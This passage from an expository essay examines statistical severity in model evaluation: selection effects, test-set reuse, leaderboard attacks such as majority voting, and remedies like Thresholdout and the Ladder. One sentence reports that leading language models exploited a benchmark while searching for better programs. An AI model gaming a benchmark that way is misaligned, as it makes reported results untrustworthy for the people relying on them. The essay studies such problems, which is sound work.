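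Bayesians also disagree among themselves. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019) collects responses to Mayo's 2018 book from eleven commentators, including Wagenmakers. Andrew Gelman, a Bayesian, dislikes Bayes factors because they force a choice among a few discrete models. George Box, also a Bayesian, thought significance tests were necessary to check whether a model fits at all.

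### Selection in the model or in the prior

Suppose an existing classifier has an accuracy of 90%. A developer trains 20 versions of a new one, tests them all on 1,000 items and publishes only the best, which gets 920 right. The Bayes factor for an accuracy of 92% against 90% is

(0.92 / 0.90)⁹²⁰ × (0.08 / 0.10)⁸⁰ ≈ 10.7

This counts as strong evidence, and it would be equally strong if the developer had trained one version and tested it once. But the error probabilities in the two cases are very different. A single version with a true accuracy of 90% would get 920 or more right about 1.8% of the time. If all 20 versions have a true accuracy of 90% and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 920 is 1 − 0.982²⁰, or about 30%.

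A theorem seems to offer protection here. If someone fixes two exact hypotheses in advance and one is true, the chance that the data favour the false one by a factor of c or more is at most 1/c, which is about 9% for a Bayes factor of 10.7. Mayo points out that this guarantee fails under selection, and in this example the chance is 30% instead of at most 9%.

A careful Bayesian would not stop at 10.7, though, because the other 19 versions are also data. Suppose that either none of the 20 versions is better than 90%, or exactly one of them, equally likely to be any of the 20, has an accuracy of 92%. A 92% version is only 0.48 times as likely as a 90% version to score below 920. Averaging over which version might be the good one, the Bayes factor for "one of them is better" is

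(10.7 + 19 × 0.48) / 20 ≈ 1.0

The published score, together with the fact that the other 19 were lower, is no evidence that any version is better. If the Bayesian began with even odds on whether there was a good version, the probability that the published one has an accuracy of 92% is now 27%. It would have been 91% for a single version tested once. This calculation is consistent with the likelihood principle because it uses the probability of everything observed, including the fact that the other 19 scores were lower.

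The result depends on the assumptions. If the Bayesian thought instead that all 20 versions had the same accuracy, a best score of 920 would count against an accuracy of 92%, since the best of 20 versions with that accuracy would typically get about 936 right.

Another Bayesian response is to put the correction in the prior. Jerome Cornfield argued in 1966 that anyone who worries about wrongly rejecting a hypothesis must think it might be true, and should give it some prior probability. In the example, each version has only a 2.5% prior probability of being the good one, so a Bayes factor of 10.7 leaves plenty of doubt. Mayo objects that the problem is with the test, which selection weakens however believable the claim was. She adds that it is incoherent for a Bayesian to lower a prior because of the experiment someone plans to run, and quotes the Bayesian Dennis Lindley asking why knowledge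 of a quantity should depend on the planned experiment.

Her objection is convincing against a prior that someone lowers merely to penalise searching. It is weaker if the prior reflects a real belief about how often new versions improve on old ones, since that belief need not change with the experiment. In either case, the reader has to know about the other 19 versions, so Bayesians have good reason to ask about tuning when the developer left out some of its results. The remaining disagreement is over cases like the 12 questions, where everyone has all the data and only the plan differs.

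### Tests as rules for decisions

Recht's objection came out of a lecture Mayo gave at Berkeley in October 2024. On the panel that discussed it, he asked whether tests might be useful for regulation even if they have little value as a source of knowledge. In a blog post, he wrote that if a century of argument had not turned statistical tests into severe tests, it was silly to keep teaching that they are. His follow-up post, "A use theory of testing", described them as "just rules" that communities set for their own purposes. One example was the A/B test, in which a software company shows two versions of a feature to different users. Recht had met nobody who thought these tests severely probe claims about software, but they are useful for quality control.

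Recht (2025) develops this into a distinction between "ex ante policy" and "ex post inference" in *A Bureaucratic Theory of Statistics*. A policy is a rule that people agree on before collecting data, and mathematicians can prove theorems about how often it will err. Inference means drawing conclusions about the world afterwards, which he considers complex and subjective. His main example is drug approval. American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and the regulator and the companies have taken this to mean two randomised trials with results significant at the 0.05 level. He thinks the exact threshold matters less than having one that everyone knows in advance.

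Machine learning suits this view well. Recht (2025) remarks in *Metascience of Pull Requests* that the split between training and test data came from practice, not from a careful application of statistics. He would require only that researchers be more open about their code, data and models.

In October 2024, Mayo accepted that tests regulate but argued that they also regulate conclusions, in *Response to Ben Recht's post ("What is Statistics' Purpose?")* and in comments on Recht's follow-up. Tests can do either only because their error probabilities are known. She also saw no reason why an A/B test could not be severe. She holds that good long-run performance is necessary but not sufficient for a severe test.

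An example adapted from one the statistician David Cox gave in 1958 shows why a low average error rate is not sufficient. Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to choose a test set for each model. If the coin lands heads, the laboratory uses a huge test set that almost never passes a bad model. If it lands tails, the laboratory uses a small one that passes a bad model one time in ten. Over many bad models, the procedure errs about 5% of the time, but anyone who knows that a particular model was tested on the small set should use the 10% figure. Recht could reply that the laboratory needs a better rule, with separate standards for the two tests. It probably does, but because the 5% average is an inaccurate measure of the evidence about each model.

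For the classifier, the approaches would report the following.

| Approach | One version, tested once | Best of 20 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor for 92% against 90%, from the published score alone | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Bayesian model of every version: probability that the published one has an accuracy of 92% | 91% | 27% |
| Rule "approve at 920 or more": chance of approving a version if all have an accuracy of 90% | 1.8% | 30% |
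| Severity of the claim that the published version exceeds 90% | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The last two rows appear equivalent only because the score was exactly 920. If the best version had got 940 right, the rule's error rate would still have been 30%, but the severity of the claim would have risen above 0.999. A company deciding whether to adopt the rule needs the error rate, and it may well accept 30% if updates are easy to reverse. Someone who wants to know whether this classifier is better than the old one needs a figure that depends on the actual score.

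The two sides met again at a conference in March 2025, which Mayo describes in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025). The philosopher Ben Jantzen argued that leaderboards let developers tune to the benchmark, so ordinary practice in machine learning violates the severity requirement. Recht was not worried. His own mathematics implied that a contestant could climb a leaderboard with a model that predicts new data badly, but he did not see this happening in practice and admitted he had "no idea why" it did not. Mayo pointed to safeguards such as hidden test data and limits on submissions, and was not yet convinced that leaderboard climbing resembles hunting for significant results. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* offers a way to reconcile the critics and defenders of benchmarks, in which both are right because they use benchmark scores for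 different purposes.

### Sensitivity and relevant alternatives

A similar requirement appears in the theory of knowledge. Philosophers call a belief sensitive when the person would not have held it if it had been false, and safe when the person could not easily have held it and been wrong. Gardiner and Zaharatos (2022), in *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested*, argue that Mayo developed a sensitivity condition independently of this literature.

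One of their examples shows why a high probability is not enough. Ninety-nine prisoners attack a guard and one refuses. Officials arbitrarily pick one of the prisoners, Ryan, and charge him because 99% of them are guilty. Nothing the officials know about Ryan would be different if he were the innocent one. Likewise, if 99 of a company's last 100 updates improved its model, the next one probably will too, but that track record is no substitute for testing the new update.

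In *Sensitivity and Severity*, Mayo (2023) welcomes the comparison but adds that a good test must also usually pass true claims. A benchmark that failed every model would never pass a bad one, but it would be useless. She also doubts that the philosophers' definitions can detect selection. Her example is Scott Harkonen, a drug company executive who found no significant benefit on ten outcomes and then searched the data until he found a subgroup of patients who seemed to benefit. The data fit the claim about that subgroup well, so readers can't see the problem unless they know how he found it.

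No test can rule out every way a claim might be false. Gardiner and Zaharatos therefore adopt the relevant alternatives framework, on which evidence has to rule out only the relevant possibilities of error. Safety helps decide which ones are relevant, since an error that could easily have happened is relevant and a far-fetched one usually isn't. Sensitivity describes what it takes to rule out an error. In their example, a wrestler wants to know whether she has gained less than five pounds. Her jeans still fit, but they might also fit if she had gained more, for instance as muscle. A set of scales rules that out, and a second set leaves only the unlikely possibility that both are faulty.

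In a model evaluation, chance is almost always a relevant alternative, and reporting the best of 20 versions allows 20 opportunities for a lucky score. Memorised answers are relevant if the test items were on the internet before the developer collected the training data, but not if someone wrote the items after the model was finished. The possibility that an employee secretly altered the scores is usually too far-fetched to consider, though perhaps not if a large contract depends on the result. In *Relevance and Risk*, Gardiner applies the same framework to cases where acting on a false belief would have serious consequences. It seems reasonable to test a model more strictly if it will read medical scans than if it will sort holiday photographs.

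The claim being tested also matters, as in the example of the cows and the grass. Jantzen also noted that there is little reason to think benchmark data represent the settings where people will use the models. A model might therefore do well on the benchmark but poorly in those settings, and a larger sample of the same data could not rule this out.

A new method may beat an old one only because researchers tuned it more carefully, an explanation that is easy to miss. Christian Hennig, a statistician who also commented on Mayo's book, wrote in response to her account of the conference that he had reviewed many papers whose authors tuned their own method carefully and hardly tuned its competitors. The old method might have done just as well with the same effort. A significance test would not expose this problem, because the new method often wins by far more than chance could explain. Hennig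 thinks a severe comparison would have to come from people with no stake in which method wins. Mayo was not sure that neutrality is necessary, since competitors have a strong incentive to point out an unfair comparison.

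## Calculations and theorems on repeated use of one test set

Luck is the easiest source of error to put a number on. Suppose a model gets 83% of 1,000 test items right and its developer claims that its expected score exceeds 80%. If the claim is false, the expected score is 80% or lower, and a lucky 83% is most likely if it is exactly 80%. The standard error of the observed score is then

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0126

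or 1.26 percentage points, which puts 83% about 2.37 standard errors above 80%. By the normal approximation, such a model would score below 83% with probability 0.991. If the developer tried only this model, the claim therefore passes with severity of about 0.99.

### The best of several candidates

Now suppose that the developer tested 20 candidates and reported the best one. If all 20 have an expected score of 80% and their scores are independent, the best score stays below 83% only if all 20 do, which has probability

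0.9911²⁰ ≈ 0.84

With 100 candidates, severity falls to about 0.41. If all 100 had a true accuracy of 80%, the best would score about 83.2% on average, so a top score of 83% is no reason to think that any of them is better than 80%.

These figures assume the worst case, in which every candidate has an expected score of exactly 80%. If the other 19 candidates had expected scores of 75%, they would have almost no chance of reaching 83%, and severity would return to about 0.99. Calculating severity requires deciding which other outcomes to count, as it did for the researcher who searched through 20 factors.

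With a larger test set of 10,000 items, the standard error is 0.4 points, and 83% is 7.5 standard errors above 80%. A single model with a true accuracy of 80% would score that high about three times in 100 trillion. The developer could try a million candidates and the claim would still pass with severity above 0.9999. The structural condition would fail as badly as it does with a small test set, but the epistemic condition would be met.

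The table gives the score that the best candidate needs for the claim "above 80%" to pass with severity 0.95.

| Independent candidates tried | Score needed on 1,000 items | Score needed on 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.1% | 80.7% |
| 20 | 83.5% | 81.1% |
| 100 | 84.2% | 81.3% |
| 10,000 | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 86.7% | 82.1% |

A million candidates on the larger test set need about the same score as one candidate on the smaller.

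Selection matters more for claims about the exact level of performance. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much it inflates the top scores on public leaderboards for language models. They repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks from a benchmark, ranked all the models again on that set, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded the same model's score on all the tasks. They then rescaled this excess to the full number of tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks, had 173 entries, with two tied for first at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimated the inflation there at 0.9 points, and seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping a test set private does not prevent this inflation, because it comes from sampling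 noise. The method treats the list of entries as fixed, so it does not account for versions that developers never submitted.

How much of a winner's lead is luck depends on how much the candidates really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for AI systems that test candidate changes to themselves and keep the best. On a fresh test set, the best measured score overstates the true one by

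(1 − h²) · σ · κ

on average. Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution (1.87 for 20 candidates, 2.51 for 100). If 100 candidates all have an expected score of 80%, h² is zero and the overstatement is 3.2 points. If the real differences are as large as the noise, h² is one half and σ rises to 1.79 points. The winner's score is then about 2.2 points too high, but the winner is also about 2.2 points better than the average candidate.

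The calculations so far assume that the candidates' scores are independent. But versions from one developer tend to fail on the same items, so each extra version adds less to the chance of a lucky score. In the example with 1,000 items, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of scores raises severity from 0.84 to about 0.91 for 20 candidates and from 0.41 to about 0.78 for 100. A correlation of 0.9 raises it to about 0.97 and 0.95, respectively.

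*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two of them were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85% of images. If they had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. For two equally accurate models, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors. Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models one could score on 50,000 images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one percentage point of its expected value. They got 257,397 when they ignored the similarity between models, and about four times as many when they accounted for it.

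### Tuning that depends on earlier scores

All of these calculations assume that the developer could have written down the list of candidates before seeing any scores. In that case there is a simple guarantee for k models and n test items:

Pr(some score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

The right-hand side is the bound for one model, multiplied by k. To be 95% sure that every score is within three points, a developer needs about 4,600 items for 100 models, 7,200 for 10,000 and 9,700 for a million. Each hundredfold increase in models adds about 2,600 items, so the required test set size grows only with the logarithm of k.

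In adaptive reuse, the developer sees the first model's score before choosing the second model. A different sample of test items could have produced different scores, and so different later models. Multiplying by the number of models therefore requires counting every model the developer *might* have built. A score on n right-or-wrong items can take n + 1 values, so there are up to n + 1 possible second models, and each of these can lead to up to n + 1 third models. There are up to (n + 1)ᵏ⁻¹ possible k-th models. The logarithm of this number is roughly proportional to k, and so is the test set size needed for the guarantee.

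In the example with 10,000 items, the developer could have built any of about a trillion models after seeing three exact scores, depending on what those scores were. If each model has at most a 3-in-100-trillion chance of reaching 83% by luck, the claim about the next model still passes with severity of at least 0.97. After a fourth score, the bound on the error probability exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. If the developer learns only whether each model beat the previous one, each round has two possible answers, and a similar guarantee lasts for about 40 rounds instead of three.

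This counting is very pessimistic, because it allows for a developer who would react differently to 83.01% and 83.02%. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a less pessimistic version that Arora and Zhang proposed in 2021. They estimate overfitting from how much information is needed to describe the model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the benchmark's test results. If a short description is enough, the developer could only have ended up with one of relatively few models.

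Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, summarise how much data is needed in the worst case to test k models. The amount grows with the logarithm of k for a fixed list of models, and in proportion to k if the developer adapts to exact scores. If the test server adds a little random noise to each score, the amount grows only with about the square root of k. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical method can do much better than the square root if the developer may ask about anything. Going from 100 models to 10,000 therefore requires roughly twice as much data for a fixed list, ten times as much if the developer adapts to noisy scores, and a hundred times as much if the developer adapts to exact ones.

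### The majority-vote attack

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how much a developer can extract from exact scores. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items whose answers are secret. The attacker does the following:

1. Submit 400 lists of random answers and note their scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. For each item, give the answer that most of the kept lists gave, and submit the result.

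A random list scores 50% on average, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The kept lists average about 51.3%, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given item. A vote among about 200 such lists combines these small advantages, and the final submission scores about 64%. The attacker can do better by also using the lists that scored below 50%, since reversing every answer in a list that was 49% right makes it 51% right. With all 400 lists in the vote, the final score is about 69%.

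On new items, the same procedure scores 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject of the test. When k is small compared with n, the false gain is roughly

(1/π) · √(k/n)

if the attacker uses all the lists. Picking the best of the 400 random lists would have given only about 55%. The extra 14 points come from a single adaptive step, in which the attacker combines the lists according to their scores.

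A score of 69% on 1,000 items is 12 standard errors above chance, but someone who followed this procedure with only guesses would reach it about half the time. The claim "better than guessing" has therefore passed with a severity of only about 0.5. Treating the final submission as a single model fixed in advance would put the severity at practically 1, and correcting for 401 independent tries would not visibly change that. The usual correction fails because the final submission was not on any list that the attacker could have written beforehand.

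The attacker learns everything from the 400 scores, without seeing the answers or needing to read the questions. Keeping the answers on a private server, as ImageNet's organizers did, therefore does not prevent the attack. A check for contamination would also find nothing, because no test item enters the training data.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 items, of which 4,000 determined the public leaderboard. They imitated the scoring of Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website that reported scores to five decimal places. The attacker's score on the 4,000 items improved steadily with more submissions, while performance on the other 8,000 stayed at chance.

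The attack is weaker if items have more than two possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) gives an efficient attack whose gain, with m possible answers, is of order √(k/n)/m. It also proves that no attack can gain as much with more than two possible answers as with two, unless k is large relative to n. This may be one reason why repeated use of ImageNet's test set, which has 1,000 classes, has led to little overfitting.

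Hardly anyone develops models by submitting random answers, but Mania and colleagues point out that the attack resembles the common practice of combining the models that scored best. Developers can also exploit a benchmark without bad intentions. According to *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026), leading language models exploited one while searching for better programs, although nobody had framed the task as an attack.

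### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

In 2015, researchers proposed two remedies that limit what the developer can learn from the test set. The first, the reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues, lets the developer do anything with the training data but gives access to the held-out test set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each model, the algorithm compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, it returns the training score, and the developer learns only that the model has not overfitted. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It also adds noise to the threshold, and it stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

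The noise serves to meet a standard called differential privacy, which computer scientists had developed to protect people whose records are in a database. An algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set O of possible outputs,

Pr(M(S) is in O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(S′) is in O)

With a small ε, replacing one example hardly changes the probability of any output. A developer who sees only such outputs cannot learn much about individual test items, and so cannot fit a model to their peculiarities. Dwork and colleagues proved that this protection holds whatever the developer does with the outputs. The developer can ask exponentially many questions in the size of the test set, as long as the number of models that overfit the training data grows more slowly than the square of that size.

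The first experiment with Thresholdout used artificial data, with training and held-out sets of 10,000 examples each, 10,000 attributes per example and labels assigned at random. No classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. A simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that correlated with the labels in both sets and combined them into a classifier, which scored over 63% on the ordinary held-out set. With Thresholdout, the false gain disappeared. In a second experiment, 20 attributes really correlated with the labels, and the analyst still found a good classifier. The experiments used less noise than the proofs require, so they show that Thresholdout can work at that noise level, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

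In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) presented the method as an alternative to preregistration, which he considered too restrictive for most data analysis. But he thought another algorithm, the Ladder, was more accurate for leaderboards.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder around the fact that a leaderboard only has to show the best result so far. When a new model beats the previous best by a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the developer learns only that the new model did not beat it by the margin. The majority-vote attack fails because nearly all the random lists get the same response, and each record also makes the next one harder to set by luck.

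Suppose that a leaderboard for the 10,000-item test set stands at 80%, publishes a score only if it is at least one point above the last, and rounds it down to a whole point. Before any model appears at 83%, the developer has seen at most two changes, to 81% and 82%. Over 1,000 submissions, there are about 167 million combinations of when these changes could have happened and which submission is the first shown at 83%. Multiplying by the 3-in-100-trillion chance for each model gives an error probability of about 0.000005. The claim that the first model shown at 83% has an expected score above 80% therefore passes with severity above 0.9999, however the developer adapted. With exact scores, the same counting argument gave a guarantee for only three submissions.

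In general, Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is at most of order

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

with high probability. The number of submissions enters only through its logarithm, but there is a price. The error shrinks with the cube root of n instead of the square root, so halving the guaranteed error takes about eight times as much data instead of four.

The margin can be hard to choose in advance, so they also gave a version that sets it from the data, using a rough significance test against the previous best. They ran it on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on judging photograph quality. The rankings barely changed, and the few differences among the top ten were not statistically significant. The competition had shown little overfitting, so this mainly checked that the Ladder does no harm.

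If the leaderboard tracks each team's best score separately, the Ladder's guarantee also depends on each developer having only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test set has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. The Baidu team used 30 or more accounts, which would require about 30 times as much test data.

Blum and Hardt suggested that the Ladder may also explain why overfitting is often mild in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found that it was often mild across over a hundred Kaggle competitions. If researchers ignore small differences and respond only when a model is well above the previous best, they in effect follow the Ladder's rule, even if the server gives them exact scores.

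### Benchmarks with several criteria

This explanation assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means. Many benchmarks for language models now report separate scores for several tasks, and users may also care about safety or cost. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) asked what happens to the Ladder's protection when people can weight these criteria as they like.

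In an example from the paper, three models are submitted one after another, with errors on two tasks of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1), where lower is better. If the leaderboard uses the plain average, the models have errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the second sets a record and the third gives the leaderboard nothing new to reveal. But a user who cares only about the second task needs to know about the third model, because its error of 0.1 on that task is by far the lowest. When a leaderboard serves users who weight the tasks in more ways, more submissions are best for someone, so it has to reveal more scores.

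Allouah and Duchi measure this by frontier capacity, the length of the longest sequence of models in which each new model beats all the earlier ones by a set margin under some allowed weighting of the criteria. With one fixed weighting and a margin of 0.1, the sequence can have at most 11 models, because errors lie between 0 and 1 and each model after the first must lower the error by at least 0.1. If users may rank models on any single criterion but not combine criteria, the limit is 10 times the number of criteria, plus one. If they may use any weighted average, the capacity can grow exponentially with the number of criteria.

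Their main theorem concerns the smallest test set, of size n*, that allows a leaderboard to track the best score accurately under every weighting while developers submit k models adaptively. For a fixed accuracy and a fixed probability of failure,

- n* grows with log k, for any fixed number of criteria;
- n* grows with √k, once the number of criteria is at least a constant times log k.

Between these extremes, the amount of test data needed for adaptive reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the square root. With a few criteria, it therefore remains logarithmic, as in the Ladder, but the constant rises quickly. With enough criteria, a leaderboard that shows only the best scores needs as much data as a server that answers arbitrary questions about the test set. The number of criteria required is logarithmic, so it need not be large. In a simulation with 2,000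 test items and 4,096 submissions, a set of 36 criteria let the attacker see how chance had affected the score of every random predictor submitted. The resulting error was more than four times as large as with a single weighting.

The proof shows how an attacker can use an accurate leaderboard to answer questions about the hidden test items. The attacker prepares a sequence of models and weightings such that each model is certain to be best under its own weighting. Before submitting a model, the attacker alters it slightly so that its score also depends on the answer to one of these questions. The altered model is still the best under its weighting, so an accurate leaderboard has to reveal its score, and the attacker can work out the answer from it. The attacker can use this answer to choose the next question. Earlier work had shown that answering k such questions accurately requires on the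 order of √k data points, so the leaderboard needs at least that many.

Hiding the scores and naming only the winner doesn't help, because the attacker can submit the altered model alongside one whose score is known, see which wins, and repeat this with different known scores to narrow down the altered model's score. Restricting the weightings helps. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, the penalty for reuse reaches the square root only when there are about as many criteria as submissions. This works only if the leaderboard doesn't publish the scores for each task, because anyone who has them can compute every weighted average.

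Allouah and Duchi also propose a remedy, the Frontier Ladder, which stores a new model's results only if they improve on the best so far by a margin under some allowed weighting of the criteria. It adds noise to this decision and to the stored results. For a fixed number of criteria, it achieves the logarithmic growth in the theorem. They consider it an open problem to find a simpler mechanism that works with realistic amounts of data.

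They then attacked stored results from four real benchmarks. The attacker used a separate set of calibration items to choose two existing language models that tended to fail on different items. Each submission was a "router", a rule that randomly sends each question to one of the two models. The attacker submitted thousands of routers and combined the promising ones by majority vote into a final router, as in the attack of Blum and Hardt.

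The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. With scalar feedback, the leaderboard showed a router's average score only if it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, the leaderboard showed a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. Allouah and Duchi repeated each attack 250 times with different random splits of the items into a reused set and a held-out set. They counted a "false winner" when the final router ranked first among the genuine models on the reused set but not on the held-out set.

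| Benchmark | Tasks | Items in reused set | False winners, Pareto feedback | False winners, scalar feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 100% | 61.2% |
| Average | | | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The final router did not rank first on the held-out items in any trial. Leaderboard scores were also less accurate with Pareto feedback than with scalar feedback. In the worst tenth of trials, the gap between scores on the reused and held-out items, averaged over the benchmarks, was at least 8.4 points with Pareto feedback and 4.1 points with scalar feedback.

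The reason the type of feedback matters is clearest on HELM Lite. A router that randomly mixes two models almost never beats the best average score, so with scalar feedback the attacker usually saw none of the routers' scores. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw results for about 13,000 of the roughly 32,800 routers, because many offered a new trade-off between tasks.

The leaderboard revealed every new record, however small the improvement, so the high rates for scalar feedback on the other three benchmarks do not show that the Ladder fails. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate with scalar feedback fell from 56.0% to 8.4%. With Pareto feedback, requiring a margin of the same size under at least one weighting reduced the rate only from 93.2% to 66.8%. Larger margins reduced it further but also began to hide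 real improvements.

All of these results concern worst cases. The attacker submitted 2,048 routers on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks, solely to exploit the scores. Allouah and Duchi say they do not know how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. A worst-case theorem gives a minimum severity that holds whatever the developer did, so the actual severity of a particular claim could still be high when that minimum is zero. A developer who submits similar models and reacts only to large differences is in a much better position than the theorem assumes.

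There is less reason to expect overfitting to stay mild when a benchmark has many criteria, because the main explanations for mild overfitting come from benchmarks with a single score. These explanations include similarity among models and attention only to clear record scores. Allouah and Duchi suggest tracing which comparisons guided later model development and then checking whether the gains persist on fresh data.

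## Controlled experiments on tuning against the test set

Textbooks tell developers not to tune on the test set, but many do so openly. A benchmark's test answers are often secret, so researchers tune on a public validation set and report results on the same data. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) lists several well-known cases. One is RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, whose developers kept the version with the highest validation accuracy and reported results on that same set.

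Worst-case attacks show how far a developer could raise a meaningless score. Fregonara and colleagues instead measured the effect of ordinary tuning. They trained one set of models and chose among them in two ways.

### The same models chosen in two ways

Each run of their experiment had four steps:

1. Draw a training set at random from a pool of examples, and split the leftover examples into a validation set and a test set of equal size.
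2. Draw 30 configurations at random. A configuration fixes the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate (how strongly the model adjusts at each step) and the random seed.
3. Train a model with each configuration and score it on both sets.
4. Pick the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.

They then calculated

inflation = test score of the model picked on the test set − test score of the model picked on the validation set

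This is never negative, because both models come from the same 30. It is zero if the same model performs best on both sets, which happened in nearly half of the runs on one data set.

They did 30 such runs for each of eight architectures (network designs) on each of five data sets, training 36,000 models in total. MNIST-1D is a simplified version of a data set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes. The other three are language tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). The table gives averages over the eight architectures, in percentage points. The last column is the standard deviation of the test score across runs when they tuned on the validation set.

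| Data set | Test items per run | Average inflation | Range across architectures | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | about 736 | 1.1 | 0.7–1.6 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.25 |
| RTE | about 509 | 1.8 | 1.3–2.8 | 2.3 |
| MRPC | about 750 | 1.3 | 1.0–1.6 | 1.3 |
| CoLA | about 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.2–0.9 | 0.9 |

The inflation is largest on the smallest test set and smallest on the largest, as one would expect if it comes from luck. It is also smaller than luck alone would produce. If all 30 models on RTE had been equally good and their scores independent, the best score would have been about 4 points too high. But the models differed in quality and probably failed on many of the same items. Tuning on the test set closed less than a tenth of the gap to models trained directly on the test items, which got at least 98.9% of them right.

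Because the validation and test sets are interchangeable halves of the same leftover examples, a model picked on one is on average as good as a model picked on the other. The average inflation is therefore also the average amount by which a test-tuned score exceeds the model's expected score. In a check on 2,000 separately collected images, the two groups of CIFAR-10 models were about equally accurate, with 86.16% correct for those picked on the validation set and 86.12% for those picked on the test set.

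Fregonara and colleagues call the effect mild because it was smaller than the spread between runs in 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and data set. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of test-tuning. Averaging over many runs reduces random variation but not the inflation, which is always in the same direction. An average over 30 runs on RTE has a standard error of about 0.4 points, and the inflation is more than four times that.

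How much tuning against the test set weakens a claim depends on how precise the claim is. Suppose a developer tunes a model against 509 RTE items, reports 75% on them and claims that its expected score exceeds 73%. For a single model fixed in advance, the claim would pass with severity of about 0.85. If tuning adds 1.3 points to the reported score, as it did for the best architecture on RTE, and leaves the spread of scores unchanged, severity falls to about 0.65. The claim that the expected score exceeds 65% passes with severity above 0.999 in both cases.

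### Rankings under equal and unequal tuning

Fregonara and colleagues found that comparisons between models held up well as long as every architecture was tuned on the test set. Averaged over the 30 runs, the order of the eight architectures was the same as under validation tuning on MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10 and RTE. On MRPC and CoLA, one pair of neighbours in the ranking swapped places, but they had been only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart, respectively. On each of the five data sets, the best architecture was the same under both kinds of tuning. On MNIST-1D, for example, tuning on the test set raised every architecture's score by 0.7 to 1.6 points, while the best and the worst were more than 10 points apart.

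The result was different when only one architecture was tuned on the test set. Fregonara and colleagues compared each architecture's test-tuned score with the validation-tuned scores of its seven competitors, and 18 of the 40 test-tuned scores overtook at least one competitor. On MNIST-1D, the third-best network would have ranked first. Tuning is equal only if each architecture also gets the same effort, which Hennig often found was not the case in the papers he reviewed.

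The evidence that equal tuning preserves rankings is stronger for broad orderings than for architectures that perform similarly. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that CIFAR-10 hardly tests the claim, because the architectures were so far apart on it that even unequal tuning moved only one of them. Their rankings also rest on averages over 30 runs, whereas a leaderboard entry may rest on one. Within a single run, switching all architectures from validation to test tuning reordered between 1.0 and 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average, depending on the data set. Rankings from two separate runs that both used validation tuning differed on more pairs, between 2.5 and 7.2, so variation between runs is a bigger problem than test-tuning for anyone using one run to rank architectures that perform similarly.

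### A test-tuned model on real leaderboards

Koleiev, Stratiichuk and colleagues (2026), in *An End-User Audit of Reproducibility, Data Leakage, and Overfitting*, compared two versions of their own model on 22 public leaderboards for predicting drug properties, such as how the body absorbs a drug and whether it damages the liver. The test sets, including the answers, are available to anyone. They chose the honest version's input features and settings by cross-validation on the training data (repeatedly holding out a different part of it). For the deliberately overfitted version, they made those choices using the test data.

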